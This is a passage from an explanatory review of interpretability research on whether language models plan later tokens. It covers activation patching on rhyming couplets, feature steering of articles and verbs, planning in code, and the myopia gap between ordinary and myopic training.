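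BERT does seem to use part of speech, but much of the original 32-point drop in word prediction probably came from damage to other information. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the test for three properties. For two of them, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property, so the original method gave no evidence that the model uses them. The third was the part-of-speech task in the table. For that task, a gentler method, which deletes one direction per label (12 instead of 240), lowered word prediction from 94.1% to 86.9%, while deleting 12 random directions changed almost nothing.

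A model may still use a property even if removing it from one layer does no damage. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers but not in the last one. The method also removes only what a linear probe can find. When they removed part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers recovered most of it.

For information about later text, the choice of layer matters even more. Suppose a probe at "questioned" predicts that the object will be a person. Deleting that information from the final layer can affect only the prediction of the next token, "the", because later positions attend to states from lower layers. The experimenter has to delete it from a lower layer and measure the probability of "judge" two tokens later. Even then, the model may recompute the same information from the states at other words.

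### Patching a couplet, step by step

Activation patching, which Hanna and Ameisen used on the story animals, tests a more specific prediction than removal does. If the model uses the patched state, its output should change in a particular direction. Rhyming couplets suit this test well because the last word of the first line constrains the last word of the second, several tokens later.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Nicole Ma and Nick Rui used pairs of prompts such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and the same line ending in "fear,". Both prompts continue with a line break and the words "and hoped that". The experiment then goes as follows:

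1. Run the model on the "fear" prompt and save its hidden states.
2. Start a run on the "fright" prompt. Without interference, the second line should end in a word such as "night".
3. Pick one position and one layer, for example the line break after layer 33. Replace the state there with the saved state from the same place in the "fear" run.
4. Let the model compute the remaining layers and write the rest of the line. The words of the prompt stay the same.
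5. Check in a pronouncing dictionary whether the line's last word rhymes with "fear". One patched run ended in "someone would appear", which counts as a success.
6. Draw 20 completions for each of five prompt pairs, and report the share of the 100 that take the new rhyme.

The result of patching can depend on the layer. Suppose attention copies the rhyme from the last word to the line break in layer 30. If we patch the line break after layer 10, layer 30 will still copy "fright" there. Patching the last word after layer 40 is too late, because the line break already holds "fright". Ma and Rui therefore repeated the experiment at every layer.

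They also checked that disrupting the state doesn't by itself produce the new rhyme. When they replaced the state at the last word with zeros, or with a state from a sentence about the weather, almost no lines rhymed with the second prompt's word.

A successful patch locates only what differs between the two prompts, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Here the task in both prompts is to write a couplet, and the prompts have nearly the same meaning, so the experiment can trace the choice of rhyme but not how the model detects that it should rhyme.

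### What probes find at the line break

Before patching, Ma and Rui trained linear probes to predict the rhyming token from a single hidden state, using 1,000 couplets for training and 200 others for testing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the couplets, and each model under study then wrote its own ending to the second line. At the line break, on average about eight tokens before the rhyming token, the probes did far better than at the same distance in ordinary text.

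They compared the line break with the position right after it, which can attend to the line break and everything before it. If information about the rhyme simply built up along the text, the later position should score at least as high. In Gemma-3 the line break scored higher, and its lead grew from 0.11 in the 1B model to 0.38 in the 27B model. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, the line break had no clear lead in models up to 8B, but it did in the largest model of each family.

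Each lead is the largest found at any layer, which inflates it. With 200 test couplets, the standard error of a difference between two independent scores can be as high as 0.05, so chance could explain much of the 0.11 lead but couldn't plausibly explain the 0.38 lead.

The comparison also lacks a text baseline. A predictor given only the first line's last word could learn that couplets whose first line ends in "fright" often end in "night". The state at the line break might contain only the sound of "fright", and the probe could learn the likely rhymes from that.

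Ma and Rui raise a related possibility, which they call passive attention accumulation. If the line break attends strongly to the last word, its state will contain information about the rhyme whether or not any later step reads it. A probe can't distinguish this from a state that the model uses to write the second line.

### Where patching changes the rhyme

Patching did separate the models. The table gives the share of lines that took the new rhyme when Ma and Rui replaced the states at one position in all layers at once:

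| Model | Last word patched | Line break patched |
|---|---|---|
| **Gemma-3-12B** | 90% | 0% |
| **Gemma-3-27B** | 85% | 67% |
| **Qwen3-32B** | 76% | 1% |
| **Llama-3.1-70B** | 75% | 2% |

Ma and Rui tested 14 models, and patching the line break worked more than 7% of the time only in Gemma-3-27B. When they patched a single layer of that model, the success rate at the line break peaked at 0.63 after layer 33 (95% interval 0.48 to 0.78). Patching the last word worked well in the early layers, but its success rate dropped sharply around layer 30, just as patching the line break began to work. They call this crossover a handoff.

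Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B showed no handoff from the first line's last word to the line break. Patching the line break had almost no effect at any layer, while patching the last word remained effective well beyond the early layers. These models apparently keep using the last word directly as they write the second line. Their probe scores at the line break fit the passive explanation, since the rhyme is easy for a probe to decode there but changing it has almost no effect.

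The small rates are hard to interpret without a count from unpatched runs, because some lines will take the new rhyme by chance. Ma and Rui compare the rates with zero, but the type of interval they use excludes zero if even one line in the sample takes the new rhyme. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, provides that count for small models. Patching the line break at every layer in models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights gave the new rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch. This agrees with the near-zero rates for Ma and Rui's small models.

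### Five attention heads

A head is one of the attention computations that a layer runs in parallel. Ma and Rui looked for the heads that carry the rhyme to the line break in Gemma-3-27B. Replacing the output of one head at a time had no measurable effect, so they ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 by how strongly the line break attends to the last word. Three heads, one in layer 30 and two in layer 28, gave that word at least 95% of their attention.

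They then replaced the outputs of top-ranked heads at the line break with those from the "fear" run. Replacing one, two or three heads changed the rhyme in almost no lines, while replacing five changed it in 46%.

Those five outputs could still carry other differences between the two runs, so a stricter test, called path patching, isolates the route from the last word through the heads:

1. Run the "fright" prompt, replace only the state at the last word with the one from the "fear" run, and save what the heads then produce at the line break.
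2. Run the original "fright" prompt again and insert only those saved head outputs at the line break.

In the second run the last word is still "fright", so the new rhyme can enter only through the chosen heads. With five heads, 57% of lines used the new rhyme. Replacing the whole state at the best layer gave 63%, so the five heads reproduce about 90% of the effect. Random sets of heads, heads chosen for attending to the comma, and the small networks that process each position separately all gave 0%.

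The 90% is a rough ratio of two uncertain rates from the same five prompt pairs, and its interval extends above 100%. Using five heads also gave the highest rate. With six to nine, the rate was between 44% and 57%, or 70% to 90% of the full effect, and with fifteen it fell to 32%. There is good evidence that a few heads account for most of the effect, but the exact share could easily change with more prompts.

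### Too few prompts

At layer 33, the success rate for individual prompt pairs ranged from 0.40 to 0.90. The 20 completions for each pair use the same two prompts, so Ma and Rui calculated the interval for that layer by resampling whole pairs. Pairs are the right unit to resample, but there are only 126 different ways to draw five of them with replacement, so the interval is itself uncertain. More completions per pair wouldn't help much. Twenty new pairs with five completions each would take the same number of runs and give much more evidence about other rhymes.

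This doesn't matter for the difference between 67% and about 1%, which is far too large. It matters more for claims about the exact layer or set of heads, and for any extension beyond couplets. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that a patching result applies only to the kind of prompts the experimenter used.

### Information held in more than one place

As in the story experiment, a patch at one position can fail because the model has the same information elsewhere. Heimersheim and Nanda compare this to an OR gate, where either of two inputs is enough. They describe backup heads that take over when a researcher disables the usual ones, and cite a study in which the backups made up for about 70% of the lost contribution.

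A model writing a couplet can get the rhyme from the last word of the first line or from the line break after it. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) blocked attention to these tokens in Gemma-3-27B. The model rhymed poorly when both were blocked but still rhymed well when only one was, although the words leading up to the rhyme suited it best when neither was blocked. So the line break can redirect the rhyme in this model, but the model can rhyme well without it.

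The low rates in the other models could also hide a use that depends on both positions. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that patching one place at a time can miss such interactions. Imagine two models. Model A reads only the last word. Model B changes its rhyme only if the last word and the line break both carry the new one. Starting from the "fright" prompt, they would respond as follows:

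| States taken from the "fear" run | Model A rhymes with | Model B rhymes with |
|---|---|---|
| **Line break only** | fright | fright |
| **Last word, line break recomputed** | fear | fear |
| **Last word, line break held at "fright"** | fear | fright |

The first two rows show the usual experiments, which give the same results for both models. When we patch the last word in an early layer, the model recomputes the line break's state from the patched one, so both positions then carry "fear". Only the third experiment shows that model B uses the line break. Ma and Rui don't report that experiment for Qwen3 or Llama-3. Their late-layer patches of the last word are some evidence against model B, because by then the line break's state should already contain "fright".

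Such an interaction may be tiny, but finding out requires the extra runs. When Kadu and colleagues ran the missing combinations on two connected heads in GPT-2 small, changing the first head altered the second head's effect by only 2.6% of its typical size in the median run.

The choice of what to count can also hide an effect. Ma and Rui count lines that rhyme with the new word. A patch that destroyed the old rhyme without producing the new one would score zero, even though the model had used the state. Counting the lines that still rhyme with the old word, "fright", would reveal this effect.

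### States that don't fit their surroundings

Patching can also produce an effect that doesn't occur in normal use. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that several common interventions push hidden states outside their natural range. They built a small network in which adding the average difference between two classes to the hidden state flips the decision as intended, but only by switching on a unit that no natural input from either class activates. The experiment would seem to confirm a mechanism that the network doesn't normally use.

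Replacing a whole state is safer in one respect, because the new state comes from a real run. But it doesn't match the text before it. In ordinary text, a line break that carries "fear" never comes right after a line that ends in "fright". Gemma-3-27B might respond to the inserted state differently than to its own, a possibility Ma and Rui leave open.

Grant and colleagues recommend measuring how far the altered states depart from natural ones and repeating the intervention in other contexts. For couplets, an experimenter could also take the donor state from a different first line whose last word rhymes with "fright". The second line should then still rhyme with "fright" if the patch itself does little harm. If many lines lose their rhyme, the mismatch is disturbing the model, and a low rate in the main experiment would be weak evidence that the model doesn't use the state.

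## Testing whether a planned word changes the words before it

A patch at the line break can change the rhyme several tokens later even if the planned rhyme has no effect on the words in between. Several studies have found representations of a later word that also affect the words before it, but they disagree about how common this is and how large a model has to be for it to happen.

### Two conditions for planning

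Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning for a word if it has an internal representation of that word that meets two conditions:

1. **Forward planning.** The representation causes the model to write the word, at least two tokens later.
2. **Backward planning.** The same representation causes the model to write a context in which the word fits.

A model that has read "The capital of Texas" and continues with "is Austin" may already represent Austin at "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". The representation would then meet the first condition. It would meet the second only if it also caused the model to write "is", which Hanna and Ameisen consider unlikely because a model can predict "is" without knowing the capital.

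The "an" in "an accountant" is correct only because "accountant" begins with a vowel sound, so a model that reliably chooses between "a" and "an" needs some information about the next word.

Maar and colleagues use similar conditions, but the goal can be a group of words, such as all words that rhyme with "light". Planning succeeds only if the words in between make the goal more likely.

### Features, circuits and a stricter test

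Most of these studies change features instead of whole hidden states. Hanna and Ameisen find features with transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate the small network that processes each position separately. A transcoder turns its input into a long list of numbers, called features, nearly all of which are zero. It multiplies each number by a fixed output vector, and the sum of these products approximates the original network's output. The Qwen3 transcoders have 163,840 features per layer. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the tokens it makes more likely.

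Setting a feature's value to zero removes the feature, and multiplying the value boosts it. If an "accountant" feature has the value 2 and the output vector d, boosting it fivefold raises the value to 10, which adds 8d to the network's output.

A feature circuit is a graph that shows how strongly the features activate each other and the model's possible next tokens. The calculation keeps the attention weights fixed, so it misses any effect a feature has on where the model attends. It also misses anything the transcoder did not learn. Researchers therefore check a circuit by changing its features and running the model again.

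In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) use two checks to decide whether a feature is evidence of planning. First, a later token, the planned one, must be among the tokens that the feature's output vector promotes most. Second, suppressing the feature at an earlier position must change the next token and at least one token between it and the planned token, and must remove the planned token from the output. They don't classify cases in which the planned token already appears in the prompt or the altered model writes nonsense.

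The Austin feature would also fail this test if suppressing it left "is" unchanged. The test differs from Hanna and Ameisen's conditions in two ways. Any change to the words in between counts, whether or not the original words suited the target. Taken literally, the test also excludes "an accountant", because no token comes between "an" and the noun, although the paper says its criteria work at any distance.

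### Rabbits and habits

The best-known evidence comes from Anthropic's 2025 study of its own model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers asked for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Maar and colleagues recount that when the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit", without the comparison to a starving rabbit. This fits both conditions, since the features affected both the last word and the phrase leading up to it.

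The researchers could also inject a planned word that didn't fit the couplet. In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting the feature for a chosen word made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time. This figure measures only forward planning. The evidence that the rest of the line adapts to the planned word is mainly examples, which are persuasive but don't give a rate.

Jacopin points out two further limits. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tools missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. They also didn't report how strongly they changed the features, which makes the experiment harder to repeat.

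### Choosing "a" or "an"

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same behaviour on a smaller scale in Qwen3 models. A typical prompt gives one completed example and then "Someone who handles financial records is", which the model has to continue with "a" or "an". Of the 458 descriptions of professions and objects they used, 353 called for "a". A model that always answered "a" would be right 77% of the time, so they reported recall for each article, which is the share of cases calling for that article that the model gets right.

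A second task tested "is" and "are" with sums such as five dogs of which four left. The planned word there is the number that follows the verb. All the models did well on the more common forms, "a" and "are". The rarer forms separated them by size:

| Model | Recall of "an" | Recall of "is" |
|---|---|---|
| **0.6B and 1.7B** | zero | very low |
| **4B** | intermediate | just under 50% |
| **8B** | intermediate, higher than 4B | 100% |
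| **14B** | over 80% | 100% |

The smaller models failed on "is" even though they could do the arithmetic. Every model gave the right number when Hanna and Ameisen supplied the correct verb. When small models had to produce the verb themselves, they wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog". Given the wrong verb, they still wrote the right number, whereas the 14B and 32B models often changed the number to agree with the verb.

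To test whether the planned noun affects the article before it, Hanna and Ameisen looked for features that were active at the last word of the prompt and related to the noun. They removed these features where the model had chosen the correct article and boosted them fivefold where it had chosen the wrong one. When the correct article was "an", removing the features made it less likely and boosting them made it much more likely. When the correct article was "a", its probability hardly changed, perhaps because a model can choose the more common article without using information about the noun. Boosting random active features didn't make the correct article more likely, though removing them occasionally made it less likely.

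Boosting also worked in the 4B and 8B models, which often chose the wrong article without it. When these models failed on "an", far fewer planning features were active than when they succeeded. The models seem to have the connection from noun to article but don't always activate the noun strongly enough to use it.

### Is "an accountant" one stored phrase?

One objection is that a model may store "an accountant" as a single unit, much as it stores a name that spans several tokens, and so could start writing the phrase without planning. Hanna and Ameisen reply that the models behave similarly with "there is 1 dog left", which is much less likely to be a stored phrase.

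The reply is reasonable, but it relies on a different task, so it doesn't rule out that some nouns are stored with their articles. Another of their experiments, in which they boosted the noun features while the models continued children's stories, bears on the objection more directly. The models often wrote the noun but seldom put "a" or "an" before it. If the features stood for whole phrases, the models should usually have written the article too.

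The "accountant" feature might also raise the probability of "an" directly. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the noun features while holding all other features fixed. Removing the noun features then did less damage, and boosting them hurt as often as it helped. Most of the effect must therefore pass through other features, including some that promote "an" specifically.

The behaviour doesn't extend equally to other languages. In Spanish, where the article depends on the noun's gender, no model chose "la" correctly more than 60% of the time. Changing the noun features had little effect, mainly because there were few to change. Results were better in Chinese, which puts a measure word between a number and a noun. The right measure word depends on the noun, as with "head" in the English phrase "four head of cattle". Swapping the noun features of one sentence for those of another produced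 the expected measure word in 20% of cases for the weakest model and 52% for the best. These rates are rough because all the pairs came from ten sentences.

### Couplets in Qwen3

Hanna and Ameisen had a model write first lines for 985 couplets. The 14B model completed about 60% of them with a true rhyme, or about 80% if matching vowels count as a rhyme. Judging by its circuits, it usually begins the second line with little planning. Features that detect the approaching end of the line then cause the model to attend back to the first line and retrieve the sound it has to match.

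Suppressing the rhyme features at the end of the first line and boosting those from another couplet made the larger models switch to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. This is good evidence of forward planning, given that these models rhyme only moderately well even without the intervention.

The test for backward planning has three steps:

1. Let the model write one second line normally and another while steered towards a new rhyme.
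2. Remove the last word from both lines.
3. Ask the steered model to finish each, and count how often it produces the new rhyme.

The model produced the new rhyme about as often from the steered line as from the unsteered one. If steering had changed the earlier words to suit the new rhyme, the steered line should have led to it more often.

Steering did change the words in between. In the 8B and 14B models, the steered line diverged from the original earlier than an ordinary random sample did. But the changes did not clearly make the new rhyme fit better. This is a reason to be careful with criteria such as Nainani and colleagues', which require only that some intermediate word changes.

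Hanna and Ameisen did find signs of planning over shorter stretches of text. Some circuits contained a feature for a specific word, such as "night", that was active before the model wrote "in the night". When they boosted such features in unrelated stories, the larger models sometimes wrote a suitable lead-in, such as "had a recurring" before "dream". But even in the 14B model, only about 10% of outputs contained the word, stayed coherent and adapted the context to it.

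### Steering 23 models

Maar and colleagues avoid transcoders, which allowed them to test 23 models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, ranging from 1B to 32B. They used ten groups of rhyming words, with 85 first lines per group for computing steering vectors and 20 for testing. To steer from one rhyme to another, they add this vector to the hidden state at a single token:

s = 1.5 × (average state for the new rhyme − average state for the old rhyme)

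The researchers compute each average from first lines that end in the same rhyme, using the same layer and position for every average. They then choose the layer and position where steering works best. In one example, a first line ending in "wing" led Gemma2-9B to write "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The two lines diverge after "above", well before the rhyme.

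Except in the models that rhymed worst, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the models produced the correct one without steering. To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues gave the model each second line on its own, with the last word removed, and asked it to fill in the missing word. Without the first line, nothing showed the model which sound to rhyme with, so if it still chose a word with the right sound, the remaining words must have suggested it.

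All the models did this more often than chance, estimated from how often words from the other rhyme groups appeared. For steered lines, the rate for the new rhyme was close to the normal rate for the original one. These results are the broadest evidence that a planned rhyme affects the words before it.

Part of the effect could come from subject matter. First lines ending in "light" or "night" probably mention darkness and the sky more often than lines ending in "wing", so the steering vector may represent those themes as well as the sound. A line about the night sky would then make "bright" more likely even if the model had not planned a rhyme. Computing the vector from lines matched for subject would help separate the effect of subject from the effect of rhyme.

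The steering also works better for sounds than for particular words. When Maar and colleagues tried to make the second line end in "night" instead of "light", or the reverse, they shifted the probability by at most 20% in Gemma2-9B and 50% in Gemma3-27B. These models may determine the rhyme early and the word later, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku had features at the line break for particular words.

### Steering answers and their grammar

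Maar and colleagues also tested questions whose answers take different articles, such as "an eye" and "a heart". They steered the model at the end of the question, before it generated any of the answer. Steering towards "heart" made "a" more common and "an" less common, and this pattern held across all 23 models. But when a question strongly suggested one noun, steering towards the other produced that other noun much less often than a question about it would.

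The steering vector could affect the article without changing the planned noun. It is the average difference between questions answered with "an eye" and questions answered with "a heart", so it may contain a direct signal for the article as well as information about the noun.

A smaller experiment with Gemma3-27B shows that a steering vector can change the grammar of a sentence without changing the answer. The model answered questions such as how many keys are left if there were seven and four were lost. Its answers began "Now there", followed by "is" or "are" and then the number. Steering from "1" towards "3" changed the verb to "are" in 52.8% of runs, but the model never wrote "3".

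In the other direction, steering produced "is" in 9.4% of runs and "1" in 9.0%. Most of these cases came from the question about the keys, where the rates were 93% and 58%. With ten test questions, that question would contribute 9.3 of the 9.4 points for "is". When Maar and colleagues added "is" to the prompt instead of steering, the model never wrote "1", so the vector carried information about the answer in some cases. But the experiment provides little evidence that this is common.

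### Planning in code

Nainani and colleagues applied their criteria to Gemma-2-2B. Its instruction-tuned version wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit" when given the carrot couplet. No feature passed both checks at any point in the line. Features promoting "habit" affected the output only immediately before the model wrote the word, which Nainani and colleagues classify as improvisation.

They then examined 60 short programming tasks that the model could solve. They classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and left 36 unlabelled. In one planning case, the model had to sort pairs by their second element. It wrote a comma after "sorted(marks", which left room for an instruction to sort by element 1 (the second element, because Python counts from zero). When the researchers suppressed features pointing towards that "1", the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and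 the program failed its tests.

Without instruction tuning, the model solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. It had planning features too, but they sometimes pointed to the wrong token. In one task, suppressing a feature for a mistaken minus sign made the model produce the correct formula.

These classifications are less secure than the examples suggest. A program contains many later tokens, and an unrelated feature can easily promote common ones such as "1" and "2". Nainani and colleagues found that some features passed both checks even though only one of each feature's top ten tokens was related to the task. The main results also lack a comparison with randomly chosen features, which would show how often suppression alone produces an apparent plan.

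### Why the results differ

| Study and task | Models | Do earlier words change? | Do they suit the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic's study, couplets** | Claude 3.5 Haiku | yes | yes, in published examples |
| **Hanna and Ameisen, "a" or "an"** | Qwen3 up to 14B | yes, from 4B | yes |
| **Hanna and Ameisen, couplets** | Qwen3 up to 14B | yes, in 8B and 14B | little evidence |
| **Maar and colleagues, couplets** | 23 models, 1B to 32B | yes | yes, above chance |
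| **Nainani and colleagues, one couplet** | Gemma-2-2B | no | no |
| **Nainani and colleagues, code** | Gemma-2-2B | in 13 of 60 tasks | not measured separately |

The disagreement is sharpest for couplets, because Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen3 models, as did Maar and colleagues. Much of it probably comes from how each group measured whether a line suits its rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering while the model chose the last word. The steering could supply the new rhyme regardless of the second line's wording, which would hide a weak contribution from that wording. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so only the wording of the second could help the model produce the rhyme. Their test can therefore detect slighter preparation. Running both tests on the same steered lines would show whether the difference in method explains the disagreement.

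The result also depends on how the target is defined. Nainani and colleagues look for a feature that promotes one exact token. They would therefore classify a model that has settled on a sound but not on a word as improvising, while Maar and colleagues would classify it as planning. This may be why Nainani and colleagues find no planning in a 2B model's couplet while Maar and colleagues find some in 1B models.

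The two studies also differ in their results on articles. Hanna and Ameisen's smallest models never chose "an", while steering shifted the article in every model that Maar and colleagues tested. Maar and colleagues included one example with "a" and one with "an" in their prompts, and kept only questions that small models could usually answer. They also measured whether steering could shift the choice, which is an easier test than choosing correctly without help.

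The choice of features can also determine the result. Jacopin steered models of 0.6B to 2.6B parameters at the line break, using features selected because they promote a particular word. In 703 of 720 samples, the injected word became the first word of the new line, and the rhyme six words later stayed the same. Features selected this way make the model write a word immediately, so they are poorly suited to finding a plan for a later word. Jacopin therefore treats the result as a limit on where the Haiku finding applies, not as a refutation.

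Size seems to matter, since larger models scored higher on most measures in the studies by Hanna and Ameisen and by Maar and colleagues, even though the two studies disagree about where planning begins. But size alone doesn't predict which positions a model uses. Maar and colleagues could steer the rhyme strongly from the line break only in Gemma2-9B and Gemma3-27B, and *Where's the Plan?* found no comparable effect in a 70B Llama model.

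There is little evidence for larger models. The 70B result concerns only the rhyme, not the words before it. According to Jacopin, nobody outside Anthropic had checked the Haiku result from end to end as of September 2026. Maar and colleagues' test needs no transcoder, so researchers could apply it to much larger open models. Without steering, the test needs only the model's text, so anyone could also run it on a proprietary model.

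## Finding out why training puts the information there

Even when a model uses a feature to prepare a later word, training may have produced that feature only because it helps predict the next token. For example, a representation of "accountant" just before "an accountant" helps the model choose "an" over "a". A finished model doesn't show what training rewarded. Wu and colleagues therefore blocked the training signal that passes from later positions to earlier ones, and Rofin and colleagues also traced how much that signal contributes to particular features.

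### How a later loss changes an earlier state

Each training step calculates the gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would change the loss. It then moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss.

Suppose one number in the state at "questioned" is h = w × x, where x = 2 comes from the words so far and w = 0.5 is a weight, so h = 1. Attention copies h to the next position, the second "the", where it is used as the score for "judge". The training text continues with "judge", and the target score is 3. With a squared error, the loss is (3 − 1)² = 4, and its derivative with respect to w is −2 × (3 − 1) × 2 = −8. A training step of size 0.01 raises w to 0.58, so h will be 1.16 the next time the model processes these words.

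The word "judge" has changed what the model computes at "questioned", but only by changing w, which stays fixed once training ends.

A transformer uses the same weights at every position. To separate the signals, Wu and colleagues treat each position i as if it had its own copy of the weights, θᵢ. With ℓⱼ as the loss at position j, the gradient of the total loss is then:

∇L = Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∇θᵢ ℓⱼ

The causal mask makes all terms with j < i zero. Terms with j = i improve the computation at position i for predicting the next token, and terms with j > i improve it for later predictions. In "The lawyer questioned the judge", the model predicts four words after the first, so ten terms remain in the sum, four with j = i and six with j > i.

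In a text with 64 predictions, the terms for later predictions outnumber the terms for positions' own predictions by 2,016 to 64, but they are mostly small or partly cancel out. Wu and colleagues measured both parts throughout the training of Pythia-410M, and the part for positions' own predictions was consistently larger.

### Pre-caching, breadcrumbs and the myopia gap

Pre-caching means computing something at one position because it helps at later positions, even though it doesn't help predict the next token. In the breadcrumbs view, the features that are best for predicting the next token are also the ones that later positions need, so no separate preparation is necessary. Wu and colleagues call pre-caching "deliberate", but they define it only by which losses shaped the computation.

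Myopic training removes the terms with j > i. In the example, it would treat h as a fixed number when calculating the gradient of the loss at the second "the", so this loss would not change w. At the second "the", the model can still attend to "questioned" and learn to make better use of the information there.

The formal definition has to allow for the shared weights. Weights θ̃ are myopic if they satisfy

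θ̃ ∈ arg min over θ of Σᵢ ℓᵢ(θ̃, …, θ̃, θ)

The last argument is the copy of the weights at position i, and the others are the copies at earlier positions. So if we hold the earlier computations fixed, no change to the current one would improve next-token prediction on average. Minimising each ℓᵢ over the shared weights wouldn't work, because the minimum could then depend on earlier positions computing information for use at position i.

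The myopia gap is the lowest loss that a myopic model can reach minus the lowest loss that any model of the same architecture can reach. A gap near zero supports the breadcrumbs explanation, and a large gap means that good predictions require pre-caching. The gap depends on both the architecture and the data, so the same architecture can have different gaps on different datasets.

Researchers estimate the gap by training one model normally and one myopically. Wu and colleagues prove that myopic training reaches a myopic solution, but their proof assumes a loss with a single minimum, which real networks don't have. The myopic model also gets less training signal per step and may learn more slowly, which would make the measured gap too large.

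### A task that requires preparation

Wu and colleagues built an artificial task in which preparation should matter. At each position n, the model receives a random number xₙ from a normal distribution and a switch zₙ, which is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. It has to output

yₙ = zₙ × [sin(10xₙ₋₁) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)] + (1 − zₙ) × xₙ

If the switch is 0, the answer is the current number. If it is 1, the answer is the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers x. The value sin(10xₙ) is therefore never useful for the answer at position n, but any of the next ten answers may depend on it.

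An ordinary two-layer model can compute each sine in the first layer, as soon as the number appears, and collect the results through attention in the second. Myopic training does not reward computing the sines early, so a later position would have to fetch ten raw numbers and compute a complicated function of all of them at once.

The losses below are divided by p, because only that share of positions needs the sines. The second column follows from (1 − p)¹⁰.

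| p | Chance that no later position needs a given sine | Ordinary training | Myopic training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.01** | 90% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| **0.1** | 35% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| **0.3** | 3% | 0.003 | 1.03 |
| **1** | 0% | 0.007 | 1.26 |

A model that always answered zero would score 1.26, so the myopic model learned nothing useful about the sines at p = 1 and little at p = 0.3. The ordinary model learned to compute values in advance even at p = 0.01, where nine out of ten of them go unused.

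Linear probes confirmed how the ordinary models did it. After the first layer, the state at position n contained sin(10xₙ) but none of the earlier sines, which appeared there after the second layer. A linear probe couldn't have calculated the sine from x, because the correlation between x and sin(10x) is below 10⁻²⁰. This avoids the usual uncertainty about whether a probe reads a result or calculates it.

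In a less artificial example, Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2-sized models to multiply numbers of up to eight digits. When the first number had four digits and the second had eight, the ordinary model got 99% of the products exactly right and the myopic model got 26%.

When the numbers had at most five digits, padding both with zeros to ten digits instead of five improved the ordinary model but lowered the myopic model's accuracy on five-digit pairs from 39% to 5%. The ordinary model may use the extra positions for intermediate calculations. Myopic training does not encourage this, because the next token at those positions is just another zero.

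### GPT-2 and Pythia on ordinary text

For ordinary language, Wu and colleagues trained models with GPT-2's 124-million-weight design from scratch on 4.6 million passages, each cut to 64 tokens. The losses are in nats, the natural-logarithm version of bits:

| Model | Loss per token |
|---|---|
| **Ordinary training** | 3.28 |
| **Myopic training** | 3.40 |
| **No access to earlier positions** | 5.33 |

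The estimated myopia gap is 0.12. Access to earlier positions improved the ordinary model's loss by 2.05 and the myopic model's by 1.93, so the myopic model got 94% of the benefit without pre-caching. This is good evidence that most of the benefit GPT-2 gets from earlier states comes from breadcrumbs.

The 94% makes the gap look smaller than it is, because a model that can't read earlier words is a very weak baseline. A gap of 0.12 means that the myopic model gives the correct token about 11% less probability on average (geometric mean). For comparison, doubling a standard transformer from 831 million to 1.68 billion weights lowered the loss by 0.08 in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (Monea, Godey and colleagues, 2026). The comparison is rough because the texts differ, but it suggests that an improvement of 0.12 is worth having.

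At the start of a sequence, the myopic model predicted slightly better than the ordinary one, presumably because it could use all its computation to predict the next token. It fell behind as the text went on and the ordinary model could use more information prepared at earlier positions.

Wu and colleagues then tested Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion weights. From the 70-million-weight model upwards, the gap grew with size, and scores on several language benchmarks showed a similar trend. They conclude that pre-caching becomes more important in larger models.

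The trend is less secure than the GPT-2 result. Training the larger models from scratch would have taken far more data, so Wu and colleagues started from the published Pythia models and trained them further on 10 million sequences, either normally or myopically. The starting weights came from ordinary training and may already have supported pre-caching. Further myopic training might not remove it, which would make the gap too small, or might disrupt the model without lasting long enough to reach a good myopic solution, which would make the gap too large. The amount of change also varied with model size, because the largest model used batches of 64 sequences and the smallest used 512, so the largest took eight times as many training steps.

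### A third source of useless features

A feature can be useless for the next token without being pre-cached. Rofin and colleagues explain this by choosing one hidden state, such as the state at "questioned" after layer 5, and dividing the training signal into three parts:

- **Direct.** The signal from the next-token prediction at "questioned" passes back through this state.
- **Pre-cached.** The signal from a later prediction, such as "judge", passes back through attention to this state.
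- **Shared.** The signal doesn't pass through this state at all, but it changes weights that the model also uses to compute it.

The three parts add up to the whole gradient. The shared part matters because a transformer can't easily switch a computation on at one position and off at another. If detecting the subject of a sentence helps with predictions at "judge", the same weights may also detect it at "questioned", even if doing so there helps neither the next prediction nor later ones. So finding such a feature with a probe isn't enough to show pre-caching.

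To measure the three parts, Rofin and colleagues train a model, fit a linear probe for the feature, and then repeat the training with the same random initial weights and the same data in the same order. At each step of the second run, they calculate how much each part of the weight update moves the probe's reading towards its value in the finished model. They call each part's total over all steps its influence.

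One test of these ideas used a task where the model reads ten random tokens and then has to write the token that most often followed "A". A simple solution takes two layers. The first marks every token that comes right after an "A", and the second attends to the marked tokens. The marks don't help predict the next random token. Ordinary models gave the right first answer 99% of the time, and myopic models 76%.

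### Squares that don't matter yet

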